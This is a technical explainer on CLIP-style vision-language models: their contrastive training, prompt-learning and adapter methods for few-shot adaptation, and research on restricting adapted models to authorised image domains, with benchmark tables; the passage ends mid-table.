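# Adapting CLIP-style vision-language models to new image domains, and restricting where the adapted models work

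## How CLIP classifies images and what it means to restrict a domain

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), released by the AI company OpenAI in 2021, is a neural network that measures how well an image and a piece of text match. Since the text can be the name of a category, CLIP can sort pictures into dog breeds or types of aircraft without any training on those categories. Other companies have since built many networks with the same design, called CLIP-style models. People who need higher accuracy on one task adapt such a model by training a small addition to it, or changing some of its weights, with their own labelled images. The adapted model usually works on other kinds of images too. For example, a model adapted with product photographs of alarm clocks and desk lamps will mostly recognise those objects in clipart as well.

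Most users welcome this, but an owner who licensed the model only for product photographs, or tested it only on them, may want it to fail on everything else. There is a small body of research on building adapted models that do so.

### Two encoders and one space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Its image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP rescales both vectors to length one and compares them by cosine similarity, which is then the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

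Nothing in this architecture makes a picture of a dog land near the word "dog". That comes from the training objective, the contrastive loss. Training runs through the data in batches of $B$ pairs. For each batch the network computes all $B^2$ similarities between the images and the captions in it, of which only $B$ belong to true pairs. Write $v_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $t_i$ for the vector of its caption, and $\tau$ for a positive number, the temperature. The loss is then

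$$
L = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{v_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{v_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{v_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]
$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the network gives to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption $i$, out of all the images in the batch. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions. A network that could not tell true pairs from mismatched ones would give every candidate a probability of $1/B$ and have a loss of $\log B$, which is about 10.4 for the batches of 32,768 pairs that Radford and colleagues used. Training lowers the loss by pulling true pairs together and pushing mismatched ones apart. The mismatched pairs come only from the same batch, and one reason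 to use such large batches is that they are more likely to contain similar images, such as two spaniels, whose captions the network has to tell apart.

The loss would hardly work without the temperature $\tau$. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with $\tau = 1$ the best possible match could outweigh the worst by a factor of only $e^2$, roughly 7.4. Against 32,767 wrong captions, even a perfect network could then give the right caption a probability of at most about 0.02%. Dividing the similarities by a small $\tau$ increases the differences between them. CLIP learns $\tau$ during training, and Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100, so $\tau$ never falls below 0.01.

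### Turning class names into a classifier

After training, the same machinery classifies images. The user writes each class name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and passes the sentences through the text encoder, which yields one vector $t_c$ per class $c$. The image encoder supplies a vector $v$ for the picture. The probability of class $c$ is

$$
p(c \mid v) = \frac{e^{v\cdot t_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v\cdot t_k/\tau}}
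$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest value. This is zero-shot classification, "zero-shot" because the user supplies no labelled example of any class. The class vectors play the part that trained weights play in an ordinary linear classifier, except that they come from text. To add a class, one types its name.

Suppose a picture of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", 0.24 with "a photo of a wolf" and 0.20 with "a photo of a cat". Dividing them by a temperature of 0.01 gives 28, 24 and 20, and after exponentiation the dog's score is $e^4$, or about 55, times the wolf's. The probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At a temperature of 0.07, the same similarities would give 53%, 30% and 17%. Changing the temperature changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes.

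The example also shows that a small change in similarity can change the prediction. If an intervention lowers the similarity with "dog" from 0.28 to 0.23 and leaves the rest alone, the network answers "wolf" with a probability of 72%. A method that aims to make CLIP fail on certain images therefore only has to shift the similarity by a few hundredths, from either the image side or the text side, and need not severely damage the image's vector. The user sees a fairly confident wrong answer, which doesn't look like a failure.

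Wording affects accuracy because captions on the web are seldom a single word and some class names are ambiguous ("crane" is a bird and a machine). On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by replacing bare class names with the template "A photo of a {label}." They gained another 3.5 points by averaging the text vectors from 80 different templates. Their best model reached 76.2% without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Learned prompts are based on the idea that if hand-picked words can change accuracy this much, vectors found by training might improve it further.

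### CLIP-style models in use in 2026

The original CLIP is no longer close to the best model of its kind. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer Google DeepMind model in four sizes, with image encoders of 86 million to about one billion parameters. The model keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the loss. CLIP's loss divides a total probability of one among all the candidates, while SigLIP 2's treats each combination of an image and a text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the two belong together. The training also includes captioning and other extra tasks. At the same encoder size and image resolution (ViT-B/16, 224 pixels), the paper lists 68.3% on ImageNet for the original CLIP and 78.2% for SigLIP 2.

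Meta has two current model families. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains CLIP from scratch on image-text pairs from the whole web, whereas earlier versions relied on its English part. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that contrastive training alone, with a carefully tuned recipe, gives vectors good enough for tasks well beyond classification, although the best vectors come from the network's middle layers rather than its output. The newest model is Clipstral, an open-weight model with 1.2 billion parameters that the French company Mistral released on November 30, 2026. It handles video and long multilingual text as well as images, and is trained with the same symmetric loss as CLIP. It averages 79.2% across the 18 image classification sets in *Clipstral* (2026). Among models of up to 4 billion parameters, only the larger version of Perception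 Encoder scores higher, at 81.6%.

Many of these image encoders are used in chatbots that accept pictures. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired each of 70 vision encoders with three small language models and ranked the 210 combinations. SigLIP 2 and the MetaCLIP families took most of the top places. The original CLIP's best pairing ranked 25th, a respectable result for a network from 2021.

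Research on restricting CLIP-style models still relies on the original 2021 CLIP. *Authorize-on-Demand* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on that model and compares it with six re-implemented methods for vision-language models. A restriction that works on the original CLIP might work just as well on SigLIP 2 or Clipstral, but those encoders were trained on different data and in some cases with a different loss, so finding out would take a separate experiment.

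### Classes, domains and domain shift

A class is what an image shows, such as an alarm clock. A domain is the kind of image it is, such as a catalogue photograph, a pencil sketch or a piece of clipart. The two vary independently, since an alarm clock can appear in any of these. Domain shift is a change from the domain a model was trained or tested on to a different one, while the list of classes stays the same.

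ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, shows the size of the effect. All 14 image models compared in *Clipstral* do worse on the drawings, by between 7 and 12 percentage points. Clipstral itself drops from 82.3% to 72.6%, and the larger SigLIP 2 model drops the least, from 84.0% to 76.8%. Such comparisons need identical class lists, though. Clipstral scores 93.9% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, toys and the like. This is well above its score on ordinary photographs because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong.

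Most of the evidence on restricting CLIP-style models comes from three smaller collections, each of which shows one set of classes in several domains. The image counts below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last column gives the accuracy of random guessing if all classes are equally common.

| Collection | Domains | Classes | Images | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Amazon, DSLR, Webcam | 31 | over 4,000 | 3.2% |
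| Office-Home | Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | 65 | over 15,000 | 1.5% |
| Mini-DomainNet | Clipart, Painting, Real, Sketch | 126 | over 140,000 | 0.8% |

Some domains differ more than others. In Office-31, "Amazon" means product pictures from the online shop, while DSLR and Webcam are both photographs of objects in an office and differ mostly in camera quality. Real and Sketch in Mini-DomainNet have much less in common. Transferring a model from DSLR to Webcam is easy because the domains are so similar, but preventing that transfer seems harder because little separates the images the model should classify correctly from those it should not. Office-31 is also small. It has 4,000 images across 31 classes and three domains, or about 43 per class in each domain, compared with nearly 280 in Mini-DomainNet.

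All three collections also have clear boundaries between domains, because the images were sorted into folders such as "Clipart" and "Product" before any experiment began. In practice, a model's owner might want to authorise "photographs from our own inspection cameras", and folder labels like these don't determine whether photographs from a competitor's similar camera belong to that domain.

### The control problem

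An owner has an authorised domain, on which the adapted model should work, and one or more unauthorised domains, on which it should fail. The same classes appear in both, so the problem is different from removing a class. Erasing the concept of an alarm clock might stop a model from recognising alarm clocks at all, but here the model must still recognise them in product photographs while failing to recognise them in drawings.

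Wang and colleagues put this formally. Let $X_a$ and $X_u$ be images from the authorised and the unauthorised domain. They follow different distributions but share one set of labels $Y$. The aim is a model $F$ with

$$
F(X_a) \rightarrow Y, \qquad F(X_u) \perp Y
$$

where the arrow means that the predictions match the labels and the symbol $\perp$ means statistical independence: on unauthorised images, the prediction should carry no information about the true class. Taken literally this is a stricter demand than low accuracy. A model that always mistook clocks for lamps and lamps for clocks would score 0% on the two, and anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the answers back and have a perfect classifier. Independence would put accuracy near the chance levels in the table, not at zero. Experiments in this field nearly always report accuracy, which is a reasonable stand-in but does not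 by itself show that the information has gone.

Wang and colleagues trained an unprotected baseline on Office-Home that shows how far an unrestricted model is from the goal. They adapted CLIP with labelled images from one domain at a time and tested each adapted model on all four domains. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Adapted on | Art | Clipart | Product | Real-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
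| Art | 85.5 | 68.0 | 89.8 | 88.5 |
| Clipart | 81.0 | 75.0 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| Product | 78.8 | 73.3 | 92.8 | 87.5 |
| Real-World | 83.0 | 71.3 | 90.8 | 90.0 |

In each column, the model adapted on that domain is the most accurate, but adapting on a different domain lowers accuracy by at most 7 points, and by at most 3 on Product and Real-World images. Accuracy depends mainly on the domain of the test images. The model adapted on clipart is nearly 16 points more accurate on product photographs, which its owner did not use to adapt it, than on clipart. An owner who authorised only clipart would have to reduce accuracy on two unauthorised domains from about 90% to almost zero while keeping the 75% on clipart.

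The table also casts doubt on the value of restricting a model. CLIP had much of this ability before anyone adapted it, and the weights of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Clipstral are free to download. Someone who can't use a restricted model on clipart can download the base model and classify the clipart zero-shot. Unless the base model is private, the restriction therefore withholds only the improvement from adaptation. That improvement may be valuable for specialised tasks where labelled images are expensive, as in medicine, but it is probably modest for everyday objects like those in Office-Home.

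### Proving ownership, limiting users and limiting data

Owners have other ways to protect a model, and papers on model "intellectual property" tend to discuss them together, though they address different concerns.

Some methods prove ownership. The owner hides a signature, called a watermark, in the model's weights or responses, or records a fingerprint, the characteristic way the model responds to chosen inputs. In HufuNet, a watermarking scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, the owner embeds half of a small network in the model and keeps the other half secret. If the two halves still work together when joined, the model is the owner's. Proof of ownership helps in a dispute after a theft, but it doesn't stop the thief from using the model on any images in the meantime. Wang and colleagues add that watermarks and fingerprints become unreliable once someone has leaked or retrained the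 model. They may well be right, though they are proposing an alternative.

Other methods restrict who can use the model. If the model runs on the owner's server, ordinary access control with accounts and passwords is enough. Restricting use is harder once customers have the model files, because the model itself must then be built to work only with a credential. In Wang and colleagues' design, the credential is a vector that the owner issues and the user supplies with each image. The owner keeps the component that generates new credentials. A credential can still leak, as a password can. Wang and colleagues say their method does not address credential extraction and replay or reverse engineering of the model, which they treat as separate security problems.

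Applicability authorisation, the control problem described above, means limiting the data on which a model works. Wang and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover credentials as well. On a server, the owner could get the same effect with a separate filter that rejects sketches and clipart before they reach the model. Anyone who had the files could delete that filter, so researchers try to build the limit into the trained parts of the model. Such a limit depends on the image and not on who submits it, so a paying customer gets a useless answer for a sketch, while a thief with product photographs gets full accuracy.

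## Adapting CLIP by learning prompts

Finding good wording for CLIP's templates takes trial and error. Prompt learning instead trains a few vectors to replace the hand-written words, leaving both of CLIP's encoders unchanged.

### CoOp: trained vectors in place of words

CLIP's text encoder converts each word or word fragment of a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers before processing it further. Those vectors need not belong to real words. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, made use of this in a method called CoOp (Context Optimization). CoOp keeps the class name and replaces the words in front of it with $M$ vectors that training can set to any values. The text vector for class $c$ becomes

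$$
t_c = g(u_1, u_2, \ldots, u_M, e_c)
$$

where $g$ is the text encoder, $u_1$ to $u_M$ are the trained context vectors and $e_c$ stands for the ordinary word vectors of the class name. All classes share the same context vectors.

The owner starts with a few labelled images per class, usually between 1 and 16, which the literature calls "shots". The image encoder turns image $i$ into a vector $v_i$, and the text encoder produces one $t_c$ for every class from the current context vectors. The zero-shot formula then gives the probability $p(c \mid v_i)$ of each class. The training loss is the cross-entropy

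$$
L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid v_i)
$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of image $i$ and $n$ is the number of images. The loss is 0.69 for an image whose correct class gets a probability of 50%, and 0.11 at 90%. Backpropagation works out, back through the text encoder, how the loss would change with each number in the context vectors, and a small step in the right direction follows. The encoders' own weights never change. Zhou and colleagues started from small random numbers and went through the images up to 200 times.

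With its standard 16 context vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp trains 8,192 numbers. The common version of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder has about 150 million parameters. A variant of CoOp learns a separate context for each class, so it trains about 836,000 numbers for a collection of 102 flower species. This variant did better than the shared context on some collections of very similar classes, such as flowers and cars, but mostly did worse with fewer than 8 images per class.

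Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 image collections, using a CLIP model with the older ResNet-50 image encoder. On average, two images per class were enough to beat hand-written templates by a decent margin, and 16 per class gave a gain of about 15 points. CoOp helps most on the images that CLIP's training on web captions prepared it for least. The gain exceeded 45 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with 10 classes of land use, which needed only 160 training images. It was 4.8 points on ImageNet and smaller still on pets and food.

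Freezing the encoders also keeps training from damaging them. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the whole image encoder on 16 images per ImageNet class, accuracy fell from 58.2% to 18.3%. More careful ways of changing the weights avoid this, but in 2021 the result was a good argument for learning prompts instead.

### Seen and unseen classes

A CoOp user can still add a class by typing its name, since the trained context fits in front of any word, but the model may not recognise the added class well. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They split the classes of each of the 11 collections into two halves, trained prompts on 16 images per class from one half, and then tested each half separately. This has become the standard test of prompt learning, and papers summarise it with the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, $2SU/(S+U)$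 for seen accuracy $S$ and unseen accuracy $U$, which lies closer to the lower one.

The table gives the averages for CLIP with hand-written templates and for three prompt-learning methods, all using the ViT-B/16 image encoder. CoCoOp comes from the same 2022 paper as the test. MaPLe comes from the 2022 paper of the same name by Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues.

| Method | Trained numbers | Seen classes (%) | Unseen classes (%) | Harmonic mean |
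|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, hand-written templates | 0 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| CoOp (2021) | 2,048 | 82.7 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| CoCoOp (2022) | about 35,000 | 80.5 | 71.7 | 75.8 |
| MaPLe (2022) | 3.55 million | 82.3 | 75.1 | 78.6 |

Compared with untouched CLIP, CoOp, here with four context vectors, scored 13 points higher on the seen classes and 11 lower on the unseen ones. It scored lower on the unseen half of all 11 collections, by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by 21 on UCF101, a set of human actions. CLIP's own scores show that the two halves are not equally difficult, so comparisons are meaningful down a column but not along a row.

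The loss explains much of this. It compares the training classes only with each other, so it does not penalise a context that pushes the text vectors of two other classes together. The comparison with CoOp also somewhat favours CLIP, because CLIP's hand-written templates were tuned with all the classes in view, including those CoOp was not trained on. This advantage can hardly account for 11 points, though.

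An owner who expects to add classes later would gain almost nothing from CoOp. When Zhou and colleagues tested each model with the seen and unseen classes together as possible labels, CLIP scored 65.2% and CoOp 65.6%.

### CoCoOp and MaPLe

CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization) was the first attempt at a remedy. Zhou and colleagues argued that CoOp's context fails on new classes because it is fixed once training ends, and so they made it depend on the image. A small additional network, the Meta-Net, takes the image vector $v$ and produces one vector $h(v)$ of 512 numbers. CoCoOp adds this to every context vector:

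$$
u_m(v) = u_m + h(v), \qquad m = 1, \ldots, M
$$

The Meta-Net reduces the 512 numbers to 32 and expands them again, which takes 2 × 512 × 32 = 32,768 weights. Together with four context vectors, this makes 34,816 trained numbers. The extra capacity alone does not explain CoCoOp's better results, because a CoOp prompt with 60 context vectors, nearly as large, scored only 65.3% on the unseen classes of ImageNet, compared with 67.9% for the small CoOp prompt and 70.4% for CoCoOp.

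On average, CoCoOp recovered most of the accuracy CoOp had lost on unseen classes, though it still scored below unmodified CLIP on 7 of the 11 datasets. It is also slower than CoOp because it has to run the text encoder on every class name again for each new image, whereas CoOp computes the class vectors once and reuses them. With batches of 100 images, Khattak and colleagues measured 15 images a second for CoCoOp and 1,353 for CoOp.

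It is doubtful that the image-dependent context caused most of CoCoOp's improvement on unseen classes. When Khattak and colleagues retrained plain CoOp with CoCoOp's training settings, its accuracy on those classes rose from 63.2% to 70.0%, only 1.7 points below CoCoOp's 71.7%. About four fifths of the improvement that the 2022 paper credited to conditioning on the image can therefore come from the training settings, which also lower accuracy on seen classes by about two points.

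MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning) adds trained vectors to both encoders. An image encoder of the ViT type cuts a picture into patches and turns each into a vector, much as the text encoder does with words, so there is a natural place to insert them. MaPLe inserts two vectors at the input of each encoder. After each layer it discards what has become of them and inserts two new ones, up to the ninth layer. The vectors on the image side are not free. At each layer, a trained linear map computes them from the two vectors on the text side:

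$$
\tilde{u}^{(k)} = F_k\, u^{(k)}
$$

Here $u^{(k)}$ is a text-side vector of 512 numbers at layer $k$, and $\tilde{u}^{(k)}$ is its image-side counterpart of 768 numbers. Because the two are linked, the training signal from each encoder reaches the prompts of the other. The nine maps contain nearly all of MaPLe's 3.55 million trained parameters, since the text-side vectors have only 9 × 2 × 512 = 9,216.

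The link between the prompts improves results less than its size suggests. Khattak and colleagues also trained separate prompts in the two encoders without a link, using 31,488 numbers, and reached a harmonic mean of 77.9, compared with 78.6 for MaPLe. Most of the improvement over CoCoOp therefore came from placing prompts in several layers of both encoders.

MaPLe did more to prevent a loss of accuracy on unseen classes than to improve on CLIP. Its average accuracy on those classes was 0.9 points above unadapted CLIP's, but nearly all of that gain came from EuroSAT, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points on only five unseen classes. The average gain over the other ten datasets was about 0.1 points, and on the flowers dataset MaPLe was 5.3 points worse than CLIP.

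### Adapting a prompt to one unlabelled image

All three methods need labelled images, and their prompts can do badly on a different task. A CoOp prompt trained on textures scored 33.4% on flowers, compared with 61.8% for zero-shot CLIP with the same ResNet-50 encoder. Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) removed the need for a training set in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*. Their method, TPT, adjusts the prompt separately for each image it classifies, without needing a label.

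TPT starts from the four word vectors of "a photo of a". It makes 63 random crops of the picture, resizes them and adds the original, which gives 64 views. CLIP classifies each view. Some crops will have cut the object out, and these tend to produce unsure predictions, so TPT keeps only the most confident 10%, or about six views. Confidence here means low entropy, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. TPT then averages the predictions of the set $K$ of views it kept and computes the entropy of that average:

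$$
\bar{p}(c) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{j \in K} p(c \mid v^{(j)}), \qquad H = -\sum_c \bar{p}(c)\log \bar{p}(c)
$$

where $v^{(j)}$ is the vector of view $j$. A single gradient step changes the four prompt vectors so as to lower $H$, and CLIP classifies the picture with the changed prompt.

The order of averaging and measuring entropy matters. Suppose one view gives "dog" 90% and "wolf" 10%, and another gives the reverse. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.33, but their average is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore requires the views to agree, whereas making each view more confident could still leave them in disagreement. Agreement does not guarantee the right answer. If most of the confident views show a wolf-like dog and favour "wolf", the step makes the model more confident in that error.

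The next table compares TPT with the earlier methods on ImageNet and four variants. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected test set of the same kind, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard network misclassified. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R contain images in other styles. CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe were trained on 16 photographs per class from ImageNet itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ViT-B/16 model. MaPLe's figures come from Khattak and colleagues, and the rest come from Shu and colleagues.

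| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one template | 66.7 | 60.9 | 46.1 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 57.2 |
| CLIP, 80 templates averaged | 68.3 | 61.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 77.7 | 59.4 |
| CoOp | 71.5 | 64.2 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 75.2 | 59.3 |
| CoCoOp | 71.0 | 64.1 | 48.8 | 50.6 | 76.2 | 59.9 |
| MaPLe | 70.7 | 64.1 | 49.2 | 50.9 | 77.0 | 60.3 |
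| TPT | 69.0 | 63.5 | 47.9 | 54.8 | 77.1 | 60.8 |

TPT has the best average, mainly because of its results on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A, and it uses no labels. On sketches it does no better than the 80 averaged templates, which need no training. TPT can also start from an already trained prompt. Applied to CoOp's prompt, it raised the average over the four variants from 59.3% to 62.8%.

The rows for the trained prompts matter more to an owner who wants to confine a model to one domain. The CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe prompts were trained only on photographs, yet all three made CLIP more accurate on drawings and paintings than a single template did. So a learned prompt can fail on new classes and still work on new domains, and the owner would have to prevent this transfer to new domains. With TPT, a person who has the model's weights can adapt a prompt to a new domain using only unlabelled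 pictures from it.

TPT needs a backward pass through the text encoder for every picture, with 64 views in memory. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024) describes a method that combines the views' vectors directly, without any training, and reports that it is more accurate and much faster than test-time prompt tuning. According to *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025), methods that store information from earlier test images also generally adapt better than those that tune a prompt. Work on prompt tuning with unlabelled data continues. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses confident wrong answers and reports gains over earlier methods on 15 collections.

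### Prompt learning in 2025 and 2026

CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe now serve mostly as baselines. *ProCAP* (September 2026) reports 85.4% on seen classes and 77.6% on unseen classes, averaged over the same 11 collections and three runs with 16 images per class. Its harmonic mean is 81.3, nearly three points above MaPLe's. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (November 2026) puts the best earlier harmonic mean at 82.7 for methods that use no extra data and 84.4 for those that do.

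The trade-off between seen and unseen classes persists with a better base model. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* includes tests on PE-Core, the image-text matching model in Meta's Perception Encoder family. PE-Core's zero-shot accuracy on the unseen classes was 85.8%, and adapting it with CoOp lowered accuracy on those classes to 81.3%. Two later methods raised it slightly above the zero-shot level, KgCoOp to 86.8% and PromptSRC to 86.3%. Both add a loss term that keeps the adapted model close to the original, which limits how far training can shift it towards the seen classes.

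The same paper casts some doubt on whether prompt learning is still worthwhile. Its own method leaves the prompt unchanged and trains a simple classifier on the vectors from the frozen encoders. On PE-Core, this method had a harmonic mean of 87.8, compared with 88.2 for PromptSRC and 87.7 for KgCoOp. Prompt learning still did slightly better on new classes, because the simple classifier cannot improve on the base model there.

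Other recent work asks how much of a prompt one has to train. Tonoy, Ghiasvand and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases*, start from CoOp's 16 context vectors, stacked as the rows of a matrix $P$ with 16 rows and 512 columns. They write it as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$
P = BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{16 \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times 512}
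$$

Each of the 16 context vectors is then a weighted sum of the $r$ rows of $A$, whose weights are in $B$. With $r = 4$, the number of trained values falls from 8,192 to 2,112 (2,048 in $A$ and 64 in $B$).

Tonoy and colleagues compared this with ordinary CoOp on seven of the usual 11 collections, with two CLIP image encoders and three random seeds. The averages for ViT-B/16, in per cent, were:

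| Images per class | CoOp, seen | CoOp, unseen | Low-rank, seen | Low-rank, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 67.2 | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 63.5 | 78.9 | 69.3 |
| 16 | 83.6 | 63.3 | 83.5 | 65.8 |

The low-rank prompt was more accurate on unseen classes at every training size and almost as accurate on seen ones. Both prompts got worse on unseen classes as the number of training images increased, so limiting the rank slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In the 2022 results of Zhou and colleagues, unmodified CLIP averages 76.3% on the unseen half of the classes in these seven datasets, well above every unseen-class accuracy in the table.

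Some of the benefit may come from training fewer parameters. In a separate test on all classes, Tonoy and colleagues compared the low-rank prompt with an ordinary CoOp prompt that had four context vectors and the same number of trained parameters, 2,048. The low-rank prompt scored 1.9 points higher with one image per class, but the two were within 0.3 points of each other with 4 or 16 images. The comparison on seen and unseen classes did not include a CoOp prompt of equal size.

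More surprisingly, when Tonoy and colleagues fixed the values of $B$, in some cases at random, and trained only $A$, accuracy stayed mostly within a few tenths of a point of the version that trains both. This supports the claim that training $B$ is unnecessary, but not their stronger conclusion that fixing $B$ is often preferable. They base that conclusion on one or another of their four fixed versions coming first in 18 of 24 settings. If all five versions were equally good, a fixed one would come first in about 19 of 24 settings by chance.

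Fixing $A$ instead is much worse. In 12 tests with ViT-B/16 and 16 images per class, training $A$ over a random $B$ averaged 88.9% and training $B$ over a random $A$ averaged 78.1%, compared with 89.2% for ordinary CoOp. The difference in dimensions partly explains this. If there were one ideal prompt and the aim were to get as close to it as possible, a random fixed $B$ of rank 4 would let training recover on average 4/16, or 25%, of the ideal prompt's squared length, and a random fixed $A$ only 4/512, or 0.8%. This correctly predicts that fixing $A$ is worse, but it also implies that prompts learned with a fixed $B$ should be poor, because they miss three quarters of that squared length. In the experiments they did about as well as ordinary CoOp's prompts, so there are probably a great many good prompts for the same task.

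Changing the image encoder can also improve results on specialised images. In *PhaseCLIP*, Catal, Gumus and Ünlü (2026) trained small modules inside the image encoder and left the text side unchanged. On five collections of satellite images, with 1 to 32 examples per class, they averaged 84.3%, against 79.6% for the best conventional method they tested. In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) found that better wording in hand-written prompts helps much less once the image encoder is adapted too. On satellite and crop-disease images, detailed class descriptions added between 8 and 22 points with frozen encoders, but at most 3 points after a small update to the image encoder's weights.

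### What the owner of a learned prompt has

Training these prompts produces small files. At four bytes per number, a CoOp prompt with 16 vectors takes up 32 kilobytes, and the trained part of Tonoy and colleagues' prompt takes up 8 kilobytes. MaPLe's prompts and maps take up about 14 megabytes, compared with about 600 for the CLIP model they belong to. CoOp's finished class vectors are the same for every image, so the owner can hand over only those vectors instead of the prompt. The customer then needs no text encoder, but can no longer add classes by name.

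CoOp's learned prompts are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues looked up the real words closest to the trained vectors. For the pets prompt, these included "fluffy" and "paw", but most of the others made no sense, and together the words didn't describe anything. The owner of a prompt can't tell from its vectors which kinds of images it will work on, and has to test it.

A learned prompt is also of little use without its base model. *ProAPO* (2025) tested CoOp prompts trained with CLIP's ResNet-50 version on three other versions of CLIP. Their accuracy on ImageNet dropped significantly, while prompts in plain language kept theirs. *Understanding Visual Concepts Across Models* (2024) reports that most learned prompts for image generation, object detection and classification worked only with the model that produced them, with exceptions such as prompts for some common objects that carried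 over from classification to detection. An owner who moves from CLIP to a newer model will probably have to train the prompt again.

This dependence gives the owner little protection, since anyone can download CLIP. Someone who copies the prompt file has the complete adapted model and can train the prompt further, as Shu and colleagues did with CoOp's. Someone with similar labelled images doesn't need the file, because 16 examples per class are enough to train a comparable prompt. The new prompt would not look like a copy. When Tonoy and colleagues retrained their prompts with only the random seed changed, the median overlap was just 0.15, on a scale where 1 means that the prompts span the same directions. Copyright checks on prompts therefore test for behaviour that the owner planted instead of comparing the prompts' numbers.

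## Adapting CLIP with added layers, stored examples or changed weights

A learned prompt changes what goes into CLIP's encoders. An owner can also add a small layer after the image encoder, store labelled examples to compare with new images, or change the encoders' weights. Changing the weights has long had a bad reputation when labels are scarce, because it often made CLIP worse. In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) attribute most of that damage to the training algorithm.

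### CLIP-Adapter: a small layer after the image encoder

CLIP-Adapter, which Gao, Geng and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves both encoders and the hand-written prompt as they are. The image encoder produces its usual vector $v$, a small network computes a second vector from it, and the adapted model uses a blend of the two:

$$
v' = (1-\alpha)\,v + \alpha\, W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 v)
$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the 512 numbers of $v$ to 128, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_2$ expands the result back to 512. The two matrices hold 2 × 512 × 128 = 131,072 trained numbers. The model then rescales $v'$ to length one and compares it with the class vectors as before. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as CoOp.

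The blending weight $\alpha$ is often 0.2, so four fifths of the blend still comes from CLIP even if the small network learns something useless from a handful of images. The low weight also limits how much the method can gain. A layer at this position receives only $v$ as input, so if the image encoder has already discarded the detail that separates two types of aircraft, CLIP-Adapter cannot recover it.

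### Tip-Adapter: a vote among stored images

Tip-Adapter, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, can do without training altogether. The owner runs the labelled images through the image encoder once and stores each resulting vector $k_i$, called a key, with its label $y_i$. For a new image with vector $v$, every stored image votes for its own class, and similar images get more weight. The score of class $c$ adds this vote to CLIP's ordinary text-based score:

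$$
s_c = \frac{v\cdot t_c}{\tau} + \alpha \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} e^{-\beta(1 - v\cdot k_i)}
$$

Here $t_c$ is the text vector of the class and $\tau$ is CLIP's temperature. $\alpha$ (different from CLIP-Adapter's $\alpha$) sets how much the vote counts, and $\beta$ sets how quickly a stored image's influence falls as its similarity to the new image decreases. A stored image identical to the new one contributes exactly $\alpha$.

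Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.250 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.254 with "a photo of a wolf". At a temperature of 0.01 the text scores are 25.0 and 25.4, and CLIP answers "wolf" with a probability of 60%. The owner has stored two dogs, whose similarities with the picture are 0.9 and 0.8, and two wolves, at 0.7 and 0.6. (Two images usually have a much higher cosine similarity than an image and a text.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5.5$, the votes are:

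| Stored image | Similarity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
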